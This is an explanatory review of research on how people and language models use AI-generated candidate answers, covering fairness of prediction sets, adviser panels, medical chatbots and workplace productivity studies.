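As a rough check, we can compare the largest ratio with the largest gap in average set size across the nine combinations. The researchers instead used raw accuracy and compared only the groups that gained most and least. The correlation is 0.66 for set size and −0.14 for coverage, which fits their conclusion. But the correlation for set size falls to 0.19 without the most extreme case, equal-coverage sets for photographs.

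Average-k sets for biographies are the clearest exception. Their average sizes for women and men differed by 0.01 labels, but their largest ratio was 1.34, about the same as for equal-coverage sets. Two groups can have the same average set size but different mixtures of singletons and long lists, so singleton frequency may explain this case better than average size does. In most of the other cases, singleton frequency and average size moved together, and nine points are too few to separate their effects.

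Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set size or singleton frequency instead of coverage. They did not test sets designed to equalize either one, so the recommendation depends on the correlation still holding in such sets.

### Replacing people with language models

The human trials had cost about £1,500 for 30,000 answers, so testing more kinds of prediction set on people would be expensive. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the same three tasks to language models and added a fourth, predicting a person's income bracket from census data, with racial categories as the groups. For the biography task, 60,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cost 82 cents. Each prompt contained the case, all the possible labels and, except in the control condition, a prediction set from a separate classifier. Each model answered each question four to eight times.

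The table gives the largest ratio as a percentage above 1, so 1.26 becomes 26%. Liu and colleagues included adoption in their regression. The last column uses only the accuracies they publish for each group, with no adjustments.

| Task | People: pooled / equal-coverage | Language models: pooled / equal-coverage | Language models, unadjusted: pooled / equal-coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 26% / 51% | 9% / 38% | 7% / 35% |
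| Biographies | 12% / 33% | 7% / 8% | 7% / 9% |
| Voices | 1% / 28% | 11% / 79% | 8% / 70% |
| Incomes | not tested | 19% / 18% | 19% / 17% |

In all three shared tasks, the results for the models and for people matched on which kind of set was less fair, but often differed on how much less fair it was. For biographies, equalizing coverage raised the figure by 21 percentage points for people and by about one point for GPT-4o-mini. The size of the effect also depends on the model. When Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, for the biographies, the figures were 50% and 66%.

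A one-point difference is well within the noise. When Liu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers about photographs, the figure for pooled sets averaged 23%, compared with an original estimate of 9%. Resampling adds random variation, which inflates a measure that always picks the largest gap.

The models also tended to answer from the set even more often than people did. When they didn't, their answers were often not among the possible labels (25% of such cases with photographs and 42% with voices). In the voice task, the model was right only 21% of the time without help and 44% with pooled sets, so it depended heavily on the classifier. All of the models were older, and newer ones might rely on sets less.

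Liu and colleagues compared five ways of building sets, including two that the human trials had not covered and that kept set sizes similar across groups:

- **Label-clustered sets** use separate thresholds for clusters of labels that are similarly difficult for the classifier. The thresholds are the same for every demographic group.
- **Backward sets** start from a limit on the number of labels and accept whatever coverage results.

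In three of the four tasks, methods with larger gaps in set size between groups tended to produce less equal gains. The published figures give correlations of 0.93 for photographs, 0.80 for biographies and 0.97 for voices, each based on five points. For incomes, the correlation is only 0.03. In all four tasks, methods with smaller gaps in coverage tended to produce less equal gains, so the results again favor equal set sizes over equal coverage.

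Label-clustered sets gave useful gains that were fairly equal across groups. For biographies, their largest ratio was 1.6% above 1. But how equal the gains were didn't closely follow the gap in set size. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of clusters, the gap was smallest with two clusters, but the gains were most equal with six. With eight to ten clusters, the gap was slightly larger than with pooled sets, yet the gains were still more equal.

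Methods that produce more singletons don't always make the models more accurate either. For photographs, label-clustered sets gave the highest accuracy of the five methods, 78.8%, although at most 11% of them were singletons for any age label. Pooled sets had far more singletons and gave 76.9%. People were most accurate with singletons, but a model that can pick well from a short list may gain more from higher coverage of the cases that are difficult for it.

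### What equal set sizes can hide

Designers can make gains more equal by helping everyone less. Backward sets had no singletons for any group in any of the four tasks, so their singleton frequencies were equal. They produced some of the most equal gains for photographs and biographies, but raised accuracy by only 1.5 and 0.5 points, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 points for pooled sets. A designer who looks only at the difference between groups could choose sets that leave every group worse off than another method would.

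Average set sizes can also be misleading when groups contain different mixes of cases. Suppose a model classifies dentists more easily than painters. Women's sets average 1.2 labels for dentists and 2.6 for painters, and men's average 1.1 and 2.5, so women get longer sets in both occupations. But if 80% of the women and 20% of the men are dentists, women's sets average 1.48 labels overall and men's average 2.22. Lengthening women's sets to equalize the overall averages would widen the gap within each occupation.

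This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the totals reverses within the subgroups. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such reversals in a larger collection of the same kind of biographies. With one common method of scoring labels, it found 20 cases in which the gap between women and men within an occupation ran opposite to the overall gap. Only two remained after it reweighted the data so that the two groups contained similar cases.

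Equal coverage has the same weakness. In these data, separate thresholds for women and men still left a 16-point gap in coverage between female and male surgeons. Gao and colleagues reduced the gap to nine points by adjusting the scores within occupations, while keeping the guarantee for women and men overall. They did not test whether the adjusted sets led to fairer decisions.

Unequal coverage would matter more under a strict system, where a set without the right answer guarantees an error. Among the rebuilt photograph sets, the pooled ones left out the right occupation for 15% of older people and 5% of younger people.

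### Does adjusting for adoption mislead?

Liu and colleagues included adoption in their regression to compare kinds of set "at comparable levels of reliance". Adoption strongly predicted whether the language models were right. In the photograph task, the models' answers were right 78% of the time when they came from the set and 38% of the time when they didn't.

Adjusting for adoption is a problem because the set itself affects adoption. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing treatments at the same value of a variable they affect generally has no causal meaning. Another textbook, *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), calls such adjustments "almost always a bad idea".

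If better sets raise accuracy partly because people use them more, holding adoption constant removes that part of the benefit from the estimate.

An adjustment can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose people judge 50 clear cases, on which they are right 90% of the time, and 50 confusing ones, on which they are right 40% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 65% with either short or long sets. With long sets, they always choose an answer from the set. With short sets, they do so in every clear case but only half of the confusing ones. Among answers from the set, accuracy is 65% with long sets and 73% with short ones, because the short-set figure excludes half of the confusing cases. Statisticians call this collider bias, and *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) points out that it occurs even in randomized trials.

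The adjustment seems to have changed little in Liu and colleagues' study. Their final measure averages the regression's predictions using each case's actual adoption, so it doesn't set adoption to the same level for every group. This probably explains why the unadjusted figures in the table are so close to the adjusted ones and rank the two kinds of set the same way in every task.

One of their results appears to contradict this. They report that leaving adoption out of the regression reversed the ranking for biographies, giving 27% for pooled sets and 10% for equal-coverage sets. But the accuracies they publish for that task give 7% and 9% with no adjustment, so the missing adoption term can't easily account for the reversal. They also cite the mismatch with the human trials as a reason to include adoption. Because they chose the regression partly for reproducing the human ranking, its agreement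 with that ranking on biographies is weaker evidence.

Liu and colleagues checked for collider bias by letting the effect of adoption differ between groups. The largest ratios hardly changed in the three tasks where the larger regression could be fitted reliably enough to compare. But both regressions include adoption, so this check can't show what happens when it is left out. Both also give the control condition an adoption rate of zero, although many unaided answers would have been in the set.

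Liu and colleagues propose that future studies control the language model's adoption rate directly. Researchers could randomly choose the kind of set and, separately, the share of questions on which the model must answer from it. If the gaps between groups stayed the same at every share, adoption would not be causing them. If the gaps grew as the share rose, unequal sets would do more harm the more often the model followed them. The same design could work with people, since a strict system already fixes their adoption rate at 100%.

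## How do people use candidate answers from language models?

People often adopt a language model's suggestions, but they are poor at picking the correct one. In an experiment with two suggestions per question, seeing them made people about as accurate as the model alone. When several AI advisers agreed, people followed them more often, whether the advisers were right or wrong. When people discussed medical symptoms with a chatbot, they often left a correct suggestion from the conversation out of their final answer.

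### What changes with a language model

An image classifier works with a fixed list of labels, so its designers can score every label and build a calibrated set, meaning one that contains the right label at a known rate. A language model can answer in any words, so nobody can list all its possible answers in advance, and two different sentences may mean the same thing. Conformal methods, which build calibrated sets, still work for multiple-choice questions. But when a chatbot lists two or three possible answers, users usually have no figure for how often such a list contains the right one.

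Language models also explain their suggestions. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*).

Confident wording can lead people to rely on a model's answer even without an explanation. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), bilingual participants saw hard factual questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the beginning of a model's response. When the response opened with a phrase expressing certainty, participants relied on it between 54.5% and 78.9% of the time, depending on the language.

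Designers can also show an argument against the model's answer. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), people who saw one explanation for a prediction and another against it accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who saw a single explanation. Their overall accuracy didn't measurably change, though, probably because they also rejected more correct predictions.

### Two answers with explanations

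*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a pair of suggested answers on questions where the model was unsure. The researchers took questions from existing tests of knowledge, fact-finding, reading long texts and spotting deceptive AI behavior. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and rated its confidence each time. The researchers used its most frequent answer as the model's answer. For questions without fixed options, they first grouped responses that meant the same thing.

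They then selected the questions with the lowest confidence from each test, 191 in all. They used some of these to tune their methods and reported accuracy on the other 122.

GPT-5-mini, which could search the web and run code, gave its two most likely answers to each selected question, with a brief explanation of each. Forty-six people recruited online saw both suggestions before answering, and could also give an answer of their own. The comparison group answered the same questions without the suggestions. Both groups could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely only on AI, so the comparison group wasn't strictly unaided.

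The table splits the 122 questions by whether the model's most frequent answer was right. Each question had three answers from each group.

| Questions | Number | Accuracy without suggestions | Accuracy with two suggestions | Extra right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | 24 |
| Model wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | 12 |
| All | 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | 36 |

The model alone was right on 37.7% of these questions. People with suggestions got two more right out of 366, which is effectively a tie.

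Two thirds of the extra right answers came on questions the model had answered correctly. The gain on those questions was statistically significant (p = 0.006), while the gain on the other questions could be due to chance (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly helped people adopt right answers and did little to help them catch the model's errors. But the published margins of error are wide, and a rough test of the difference between the two gains gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the contrast is uncertain.

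The benefit shrank when the researchers let the three people in each group vote. The majority answer was right on 35.2% of questions without suggestions and 38.5% with them, a difference of four questions. Voting raised accuracy by almost seven percentage points for people without suggestions, but by only 0.2 points for people with them. This may be because people who see the same two suggestions make the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct.

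The suggestions also made little difference to the wider project of combining human and AI answers across all 952 test questions. The model alone answered 68.9% correctly. The best rule for choosing between its answers and those of people with suggestions reached 69.3%, as did the best rule for people without suggestions. Under all of these rules, people decided only a small share of the questions, because the model was usually more accurate.

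### What counts as adopting one of two suggestions

Xu and colleagues report that people adopted the AI suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. This 16-point gap is similar to the gap in experiments with single suggestions. But people in this study saw two suggestions, so "adopted" and "wrong" could each mean several things.

"Wrong" here means the model's most frequent answer was wrong. One of the two suggestions could still be right, especially since the model generated them separately, with web search available.

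The researchers don't define "adopted", but the most natural reading is that an answer counts as adopted if it matches either suggestion. Their figures rule out counting only answers that match the model's most frequent one. If that were the definition, everyone who adopted the answer would be right when it was right, so accuracy on those questions would be at least 77%, but it was 60.9%. On questions where the model was wrong, no adopted answers would be right, but 22.0% were.

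On that reading, 61 of every 100 answers to the questions the model got wrong came from the suggestions. About 13 of those 61 were right and 48 were wrong, so the 61% overstates how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. People would also have given some of the 48 wrong answers without the suggestions.

On the same reading, at least 16 of every 100 answers people gave were wrong ones taken from the suggestions, even when the model was right.

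When the model was wrong, people who rejected its suggestions were right 28.9% of the time, compared with 22.0% for those who adopted one. This doesn't show that adopting a suggestion lowered accuracy, because people who already know the answer can more easily reject a wrong suggestion. With roughly 230 answers in total, a seven-point difference could also easily be due to chance. On these questions, people with suggestions were still slightly more accurate overall than people without them.

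In a separate analysis of all 191 questions, the researchers called suggestions inaccurate only if neither was right. They then compared the majority answers of people with and without help, and found four kinds of case worth examining:

| Suggestions | What happened | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither right | People with suggestions were right anyway | 18 |
| Neither right | Only people without suggestions were right | 15 |
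| One right | People adopted the right suggestion and improved | 24 |
| One right | People failed to adopt the right suggestion | 20 |

The researchers concluded from these cases that suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check. In a long story, for example, a suggestion could direct a reader to the relevant passage. Suggestions did more harm on tedious questions, where a careful person could have worked out the answer but people could accept a plausible suggestion instead.

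When people missed a correct suggestion on reasoning and science questions, it was often the second of the two. The researchers suspect that people fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second. But favoring the first may be sensible if it is usually better. Shuffling the order in an experiment could separate the effect of position from that of quality.

### Panels of AI advisers

People shown two different suggestions from one model have to choose between them, but when several advisers agree, people see only one answer and it seems better supported. *More Isn't Always Better* tested the effect of this apparent support with panels of one, three or five AI advisers. In the main experiment, 260 participants each judged 50 profiles in one of three tasks: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would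 want a second date.

The advisers were decision trees, not language models. A decision tree is a simple model that reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each adviser was right on exactly 35 of the 50 profiles. GPT-4o turned the main factors behind each prediction into a written explanation. Participants saw the advisers one after another, between giving their first and final answers.

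In two of the tasks, people were more accurate with three advisers than with one. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. The number of advisers made no clear difference to accuracy in the reoffending task. Five advisers were not clearly better than one in any task.

A larger panel could have helped more in principle. If advisers with 70% accuracy made errors independently, the majority would be right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. But the real advisers probably shared many errors, because the researchers trained them on the same kind of data. People also didn't always follow the majority.

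How often people switched to the majority's answer depended much more on how far the advisers agreed than on the size of the panel, which had no clear effect. The table gives switch rates for each split, such as 4–1 for four advisers against one. The last row shows how often the majority would be right if each adviser was right 70% of the time and made errors independently.

| Task | One adviser | 3–0 | 2–1 | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
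|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 84% | 44% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 56% | 28% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 43% | 63% | 35% | 65% | 42% | 28% |
| *Majority right, if errors were independent* | 70% | 93% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 70% |

With five advisers, a single dissenter lowered the switch rate by 29 points for reoffending and 23 points for dating. The rate also fell by 14 points for incomes, but that drop wasn't statistically clear. With three advisers, one dissenter lowered the switch rate by 28 to 40 points.

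Unanimous advisers are more likely to be right, so it is reasonable to follow them more often. But people barely distinguished between unanimous panels that were right and those that were wrong. When three advisers agreed on an income that differed from the participant's answer, the participant switched 90% of the time if the panel was right and 79% if it was wrong. The rates were 54% and 58% for reoffending, and 59% and 68% for dating. The figures for wrong panels are noisy, because few unanimous panels were wrong and some participants saw hardly any.

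Disagreement among advisers made people more cautious but not clearly more selective. When three advisers split two to one, people switched to the majority's answer less often, whether it was right or wrong. In every task, the rates of switching to right and wrong majorities differed by only two to six percentage points. *More Isn't Always Better* describes dissent as a way to reduce pressure to conform. The lower switch rates fit that description, but they don't show that people used the dissent to work out which answer was right.

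People also switched less often when advisers split 3–2 than when there was a single adviser, although a 3–2 majority would be as reliable as a single adviser if errors were independent. This caution may have been sensible, because real advisers with similar training disagree mostly on hard profiles, where the majority is likely to be less accurate than usual. Near-even splits also lowered people's confidence in the income and reoffending tasks, and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

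The researchers didn't assign the splits at random, so unanimous profiles were probably easier than divided ones, which may explain some of the difference in switch rates. Participants' comments still suggest that agreement itself had an effect. Some treated the panel as a vote, while others said they felt pressure to go along with it.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Agreement among advisers deserves more weight when they make different mistakes. If five advisers with 70% accuracy always made the same errors, their unanimous answer would be right 70% of the time, compared with 99% if their errors were independent. A person who sees five matching answers can't tell whether the advisers share the same errors.

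Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On questions with three wrong options, two models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. Two related models from Meta matched 97% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models. Replacing weaker models with more accurate ones may make each model more reliable but make their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

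*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern among 15 models. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, so a list of all their answers would have had high coverage, but someone would still have had to pick the right answer from it. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%.

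In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), participants saw either one or several responses from the same model. Seeing several did not significantly change how they rated the system, but in interviews people described checking the responses against each other for consistency, even though repeated answers from one model are not independent.

Agreement among a model's answers to the same question gives some indication of whether it is right. Xu and colleagues tested this on the 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, using 20 answers to each. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, its answers agreed more on the right one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

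### Suggestions that get lost in conversation

The experiments above showed people the suggestions directly. In an ordinary conversation with a language model, people must first describe the problem, then find the possible answers in the replies and decide which to keep. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured what happens during this process in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026).

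In one study, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios, such as a young man with a sudden, severe headache. They had to choose a course of action, from staying home to calling an ambulance, and name every condition they considered relevant to that choice. Four doctors had compiled a list of relevant conditions for each scenario. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

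The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer. If every correct final answer came from the chatbot, people kept a relevant condition after only about half of the conversations that contained one. The true share may be lower, because some people could have thought of the condition themselves.

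The people with chatbots were worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. They were also no better at choosing a course of action.

Part of the loss came from people not telling the models enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In another comparison, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

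*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this loss the "preformulation gap" because it happens before the model has a well-formed question to answer. Doctors close the gap by asking about the patient's history. The paper cites a classic study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

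The rest of the loss came from how people chose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. They discarded relevant and irrelevant suggestions at similar rates, so the low adoption rate reflects little careful selection.

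Replacing the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o hid much of the problem. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their success on each scenario was unrelated to that of real people.

All three models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may generate better questions, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their results are only a lower bound on what such systems can do. They also warn that when a model scores higher on its own, the people using it may not do better.

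People with medical training have done much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Training may help people recognize a good suggestion and know which symptoms to report. But the two trials used different cases and asked for different kinds of answer, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference is due to training.

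Laying the suggestions out for comparison may also prevent some of the loss. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a system in which 70 clinicians and an AI each assessed a case independently. The AI then summarized where the two assessments agreed and differed, and commented on each. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which wasn't significantly different from either group. The trial changed both the advice and its presentation, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the summary.

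## Does higher adoption raise performance at work?

Workers who follow an AI tool's suggestions more often tend to gain more from it, but following them may not cause the gain. Better suggestions and easier tasks raise both adoption and performance. Both are also higher among keen workers, who may try harder at everything. Employers and researchers have sometimes randomly assigned who gets a tool, or which tasks people may use it for, but workers still chose how many suggestions to accept. These experiments therefore measure the effect of having a tool more reliably than the effect of adopting its suggestions.

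Suppose the more motivated half of a company's support agents resolve 2.4 customer problems an hour and follow half of an AI tool's suggestions, while the other half resolve 2.0 and follow a fifth. The agents who follow the tool most will be 20% more productive even if it is useless. Comparing each agent with their own record from before the tool arrived removes that difference, but the more motivated agents may also be improving faster, with or without the tool.

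Workplaces rarely have an answer key either, so researchers measure speed, customer ratings, or errors that outside experts find later.

### Following suggestions in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. During each chat, an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could send, edit or ignore its suggestions. The tool raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average.

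Managers chose who got the tool and when, so access was not random. The researchers compared each agent's change after getting the tool with the change among agents who didn't have it yet. This removes the effects of lasting differences between agents and of events that affect everyone, such as tax season. The comparison would be misleading if managers tended to pick agents who were about to improve anyway. The company had also run a randomized pilot with about 50 workers, which gave similar results. But the researchers had no record of who was in its control group, so they compared the pilot's users with all the other agents.

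Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the adoption rate "adherence". They counted an agent as following a suggestion if the agent copied it or typed something very similar, and they left out messages for which the tool made no suggestion. Average adherence was 38%.

The researchers then sorted agents into fifths by their adherence in the first month. Productivity rose by about 10% in the lowest fifth and close to 25% in the highest, with the gains growing steadily in between.

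The paper offers two explanations besides a direct effect of following suggestions. Agents who follow more suggestions may have become more productive for other reasons, or agents may follow suggestions more when the suggestions suit them. In the second case, the suggestions do help, but pushing reluctant agents to follow more of them would raise productivity less than the comparison implies.

To examine this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked how adherence changed over time. The third of agents with the lowest initial adherence followed under 20% of suggestions at first, but their rate had risen by more than half by the fifth month. The third with the highest initial adherence stayed just above 50%. Agents with over a year of experience started at 30%, compared with 37% for those with under three months, and the two groups' rates converged after five months. The researchers reason that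 if low adherence had simply suited some agents, their rates would have stayed low.

The rise suggests that skeptical agents came to value the tool, but some of them probably landed in the lowest third because of an unusual first month, and their adherence would have risen anyway. The most skilled agents also increased their adherence as quickly as everyone else, although they gained little speed and the quality of their chats fell slightly, so greater use doesn't necessarily mean that agents benefit more.

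Agents of all skill levels followed the tool's suggestions at similar rates, but their gains depended heavily on skill. Agents in the lowest fifth for skill resolved 36% more problems per hour with the tool, while those in the highest fifth had no significant gain. This fits the gain formula, in which a suggestion helps only if it improves on what the person would have done alone. The adherence measure may also overstate the tool's influence on the best agents. The developers gave extra weight to top performers' chats when training the tool, so these agents may often have typed something similar without it.

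Following suggestions may also have benefits that last beyond the chat. When the tool broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they got it. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that agents learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. But outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and agents who follow suggestions closely may learn faster anyway.

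### Random access at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. In early 2024, the company gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 first-year support agents for four weeks. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send the text with one click, edit it first, or ignore it.

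Agents with access used a suggestion in 21.5% of their chats, usually without editing it. About 18% of them never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat. Agents with lower past ratings used it more. Usage was also higher when a customer was making first contact and when the agent had fewer other chats open. Simply comparing chats with and without the assistant would therefore have mixed its effect with the effects of differences in agents, problems and workload.

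Giving agents access at random avoids this. Agents with access identified the customer's problem about 8% faster and finished chats about 1% faster. Their average rating rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change, probably because the assistant gave agents no new powers to solve it.

These figures are averages over everyone with access, including people who ignored the assistant. To estimate the effect of using it, Ni and colleagues treat randomly assigned access as an "instrument", meaning that it affects results only by changing how much people use the assistant. In the ratings data, access raised usage by 22.8 percentage points and ratings by 0.042 points. If the whole gain came from the extra usage, going from no use to use in every chat would raise ratings by 0.042 divided by 0.228, or 0.184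 points.

This estimate applies only to agents who used the assistant because they got access. It also assumes that a suggestion has no effect unless the agent sends some of it. An agent who reads a correct diagnosis and then types a reply from scratch counts as not using the assistant. If such agents also benefit, the calculation counts their gains as coming from chats in which agents sent suggestions, and so overstates the effect of each use. Ni and colleagues found no significant effects among agents who never used the assistant, which gives the assumption some support. But those agents may have ignored the suggestions, so the result is only weak evidence about agents who read suggestions without sending them.

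Agents who adopted more suggestions were not better at telling good ones from bad. The researchers checked whether the problem named in a suggestion matched the one the agent recorded at the end of the chat. Agents with the lowest past ratings adopted 40.4% of matching suggestions and 37.0% of the others. Agents with the highest past ratings adopted 19.7% and 15.5%. The gaps were only 3.4 and 4.2 points, but a match is just a rough sign that a suggestion was right.

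Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest past ratings and lowered them by 0.28 points for the fifth with the highest. The top agents used the assistant least, so overreliance probably doesn't explain the drop in their ratings. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked. After using it, top agents seemed to spend longer in other chats and took longer to reply, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes.

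The effects on ratings in these two groups may be exaggerated. Some agents had very high or low past ratings partly by luck, so their later ratings would have moved toward the average anyway. Comparing them with control agents from the same group removes this problem, but only if the analysis lets each group follow its own trend over time. The estimates for full use are also surprisingly large: a gain of 2.1 points on a five-point scale for the bottom group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their own data for this drift toward the average and found no strong sign of it.

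The difference between access and use matters in office work too. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at 56 large firms in which randomly chosen workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Office software. Access reduced time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. The reduction was 3.6 hours among people who used the tool in more than half of the weeks. Only the first figure follows from random assignment alone, because workers chose how often to use the tool.

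### Accepted code

Software companies can easily record how often programmers accept suggested code, so the acceptance rate became an early measure of whether coding tools were useful. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) tested this measure on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The researchers, who worked at GitHub, matched about 2,000 survey responses with usage logs. Programmers accepted 27% of suggestions on average, and those who accepted more reported feeling more productive.

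The correlation between acceptance and perceived productivity was 0.24, so acceptance accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt. It was still a better predictor than the other measures the researchers tried, including how often accepted code remained unchanged 30 seconds to ten minutes later. But the study was not randomized and measured only perceived productivity. A programmer who likes the tool may accept more of its code and also answer a survey about it more favorably.

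A later study, *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), measured the work itself. In it, 243 people, mostly computer science students, spent 35 minutes on short programming tasks. Some worked without AI, and others got help from one of several language models, either as suggestions in the code or through a chat window. The researchers assigned people at random, except to GPT-4o, which they added later. The table covers the three models that offered suggestions in the code, but the times also include people who chatted with the same type of model.

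| Model | Code suggestions accepted | Time per task compared with no AI (400 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 64 seconds shorter (p = 0.12) |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 78 seconds shorter (p = 0.04) |

People accepted the fewest suggestions from CodeLlama-34b but seemed to save almost as much time with it as with GPT-3.5. They accepted more from the smaller CodeLlama-7b and saved no time with it. The samples were small, and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance (p = 0.19). No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed. Still, a company that chose between the CodeLlama models by acceptance rate would probably have picked the worse one.

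Accepting code takes one keystroke, and Mozannar and colleagues note that people often accept a suggestion just to see it formatted in the editor, then delete it or check it later. Participants also complained about unfinished suggestions, which they would have had to complete themselves. When the researchers tracked accepted code for up to a minute, code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived unchanged more often than code from CodeLlama-7b. These survival rates match the time savings better than acceptance rates do. Ziegler and colleagues found that acceptance was the better predictor, but they were predicting how productive people felt.

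People were also three to ten times as likely to accept a suggestion they had asked for as one that appeared automatically. A company could therefore raise its acceptance rate by showing suggestions only on request, without improving the code.

### When reading suggestions costs more than it saves

Rejected suggestions take time too. Suppose a programmer spends two minutes requesting, waiting for and checking each suggestion, and each accepted one saves four minutes of work. The programmer must then accept more than half of them to save time overall. At a 44% acceptance rate, the programmer loses an average of about 14 seconds per suggestion. Accepting more wouldn't necessarily help, because the extra suggestions would probably be worse. If the programmer accepted 60% but had to fix more of the code, so that each accepted suggestion saved only three minutes on average, the loss would still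 be 12 seconds per suggestion.

Those times are invented, but experienced programmers may have been in a similar position in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 16 developers at the research organization METR. The developers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without permission to use AI.

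Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Their impressions were wrong even about the direction of the effect, which is a reason to be cautious about the link Ziegler and colleagues found.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Becker and colleagues consider the AI's low reliability one of five likely causes of the slowdown, along with the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects. But the trial randomized whether developers could use AI, not how many suggestions they accepted, so it can't show how accepting more or fewer would have affected the time they took.

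Coding tools have changed greatly since then. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with over 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Many now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

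METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the trial tended to miss the developers and tasks that AI would help most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged people too. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

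High adoption makes its own effects harder to measure, because researchers can't randomly assign tasks to be done without AI if people will no longer do those tasks without it.

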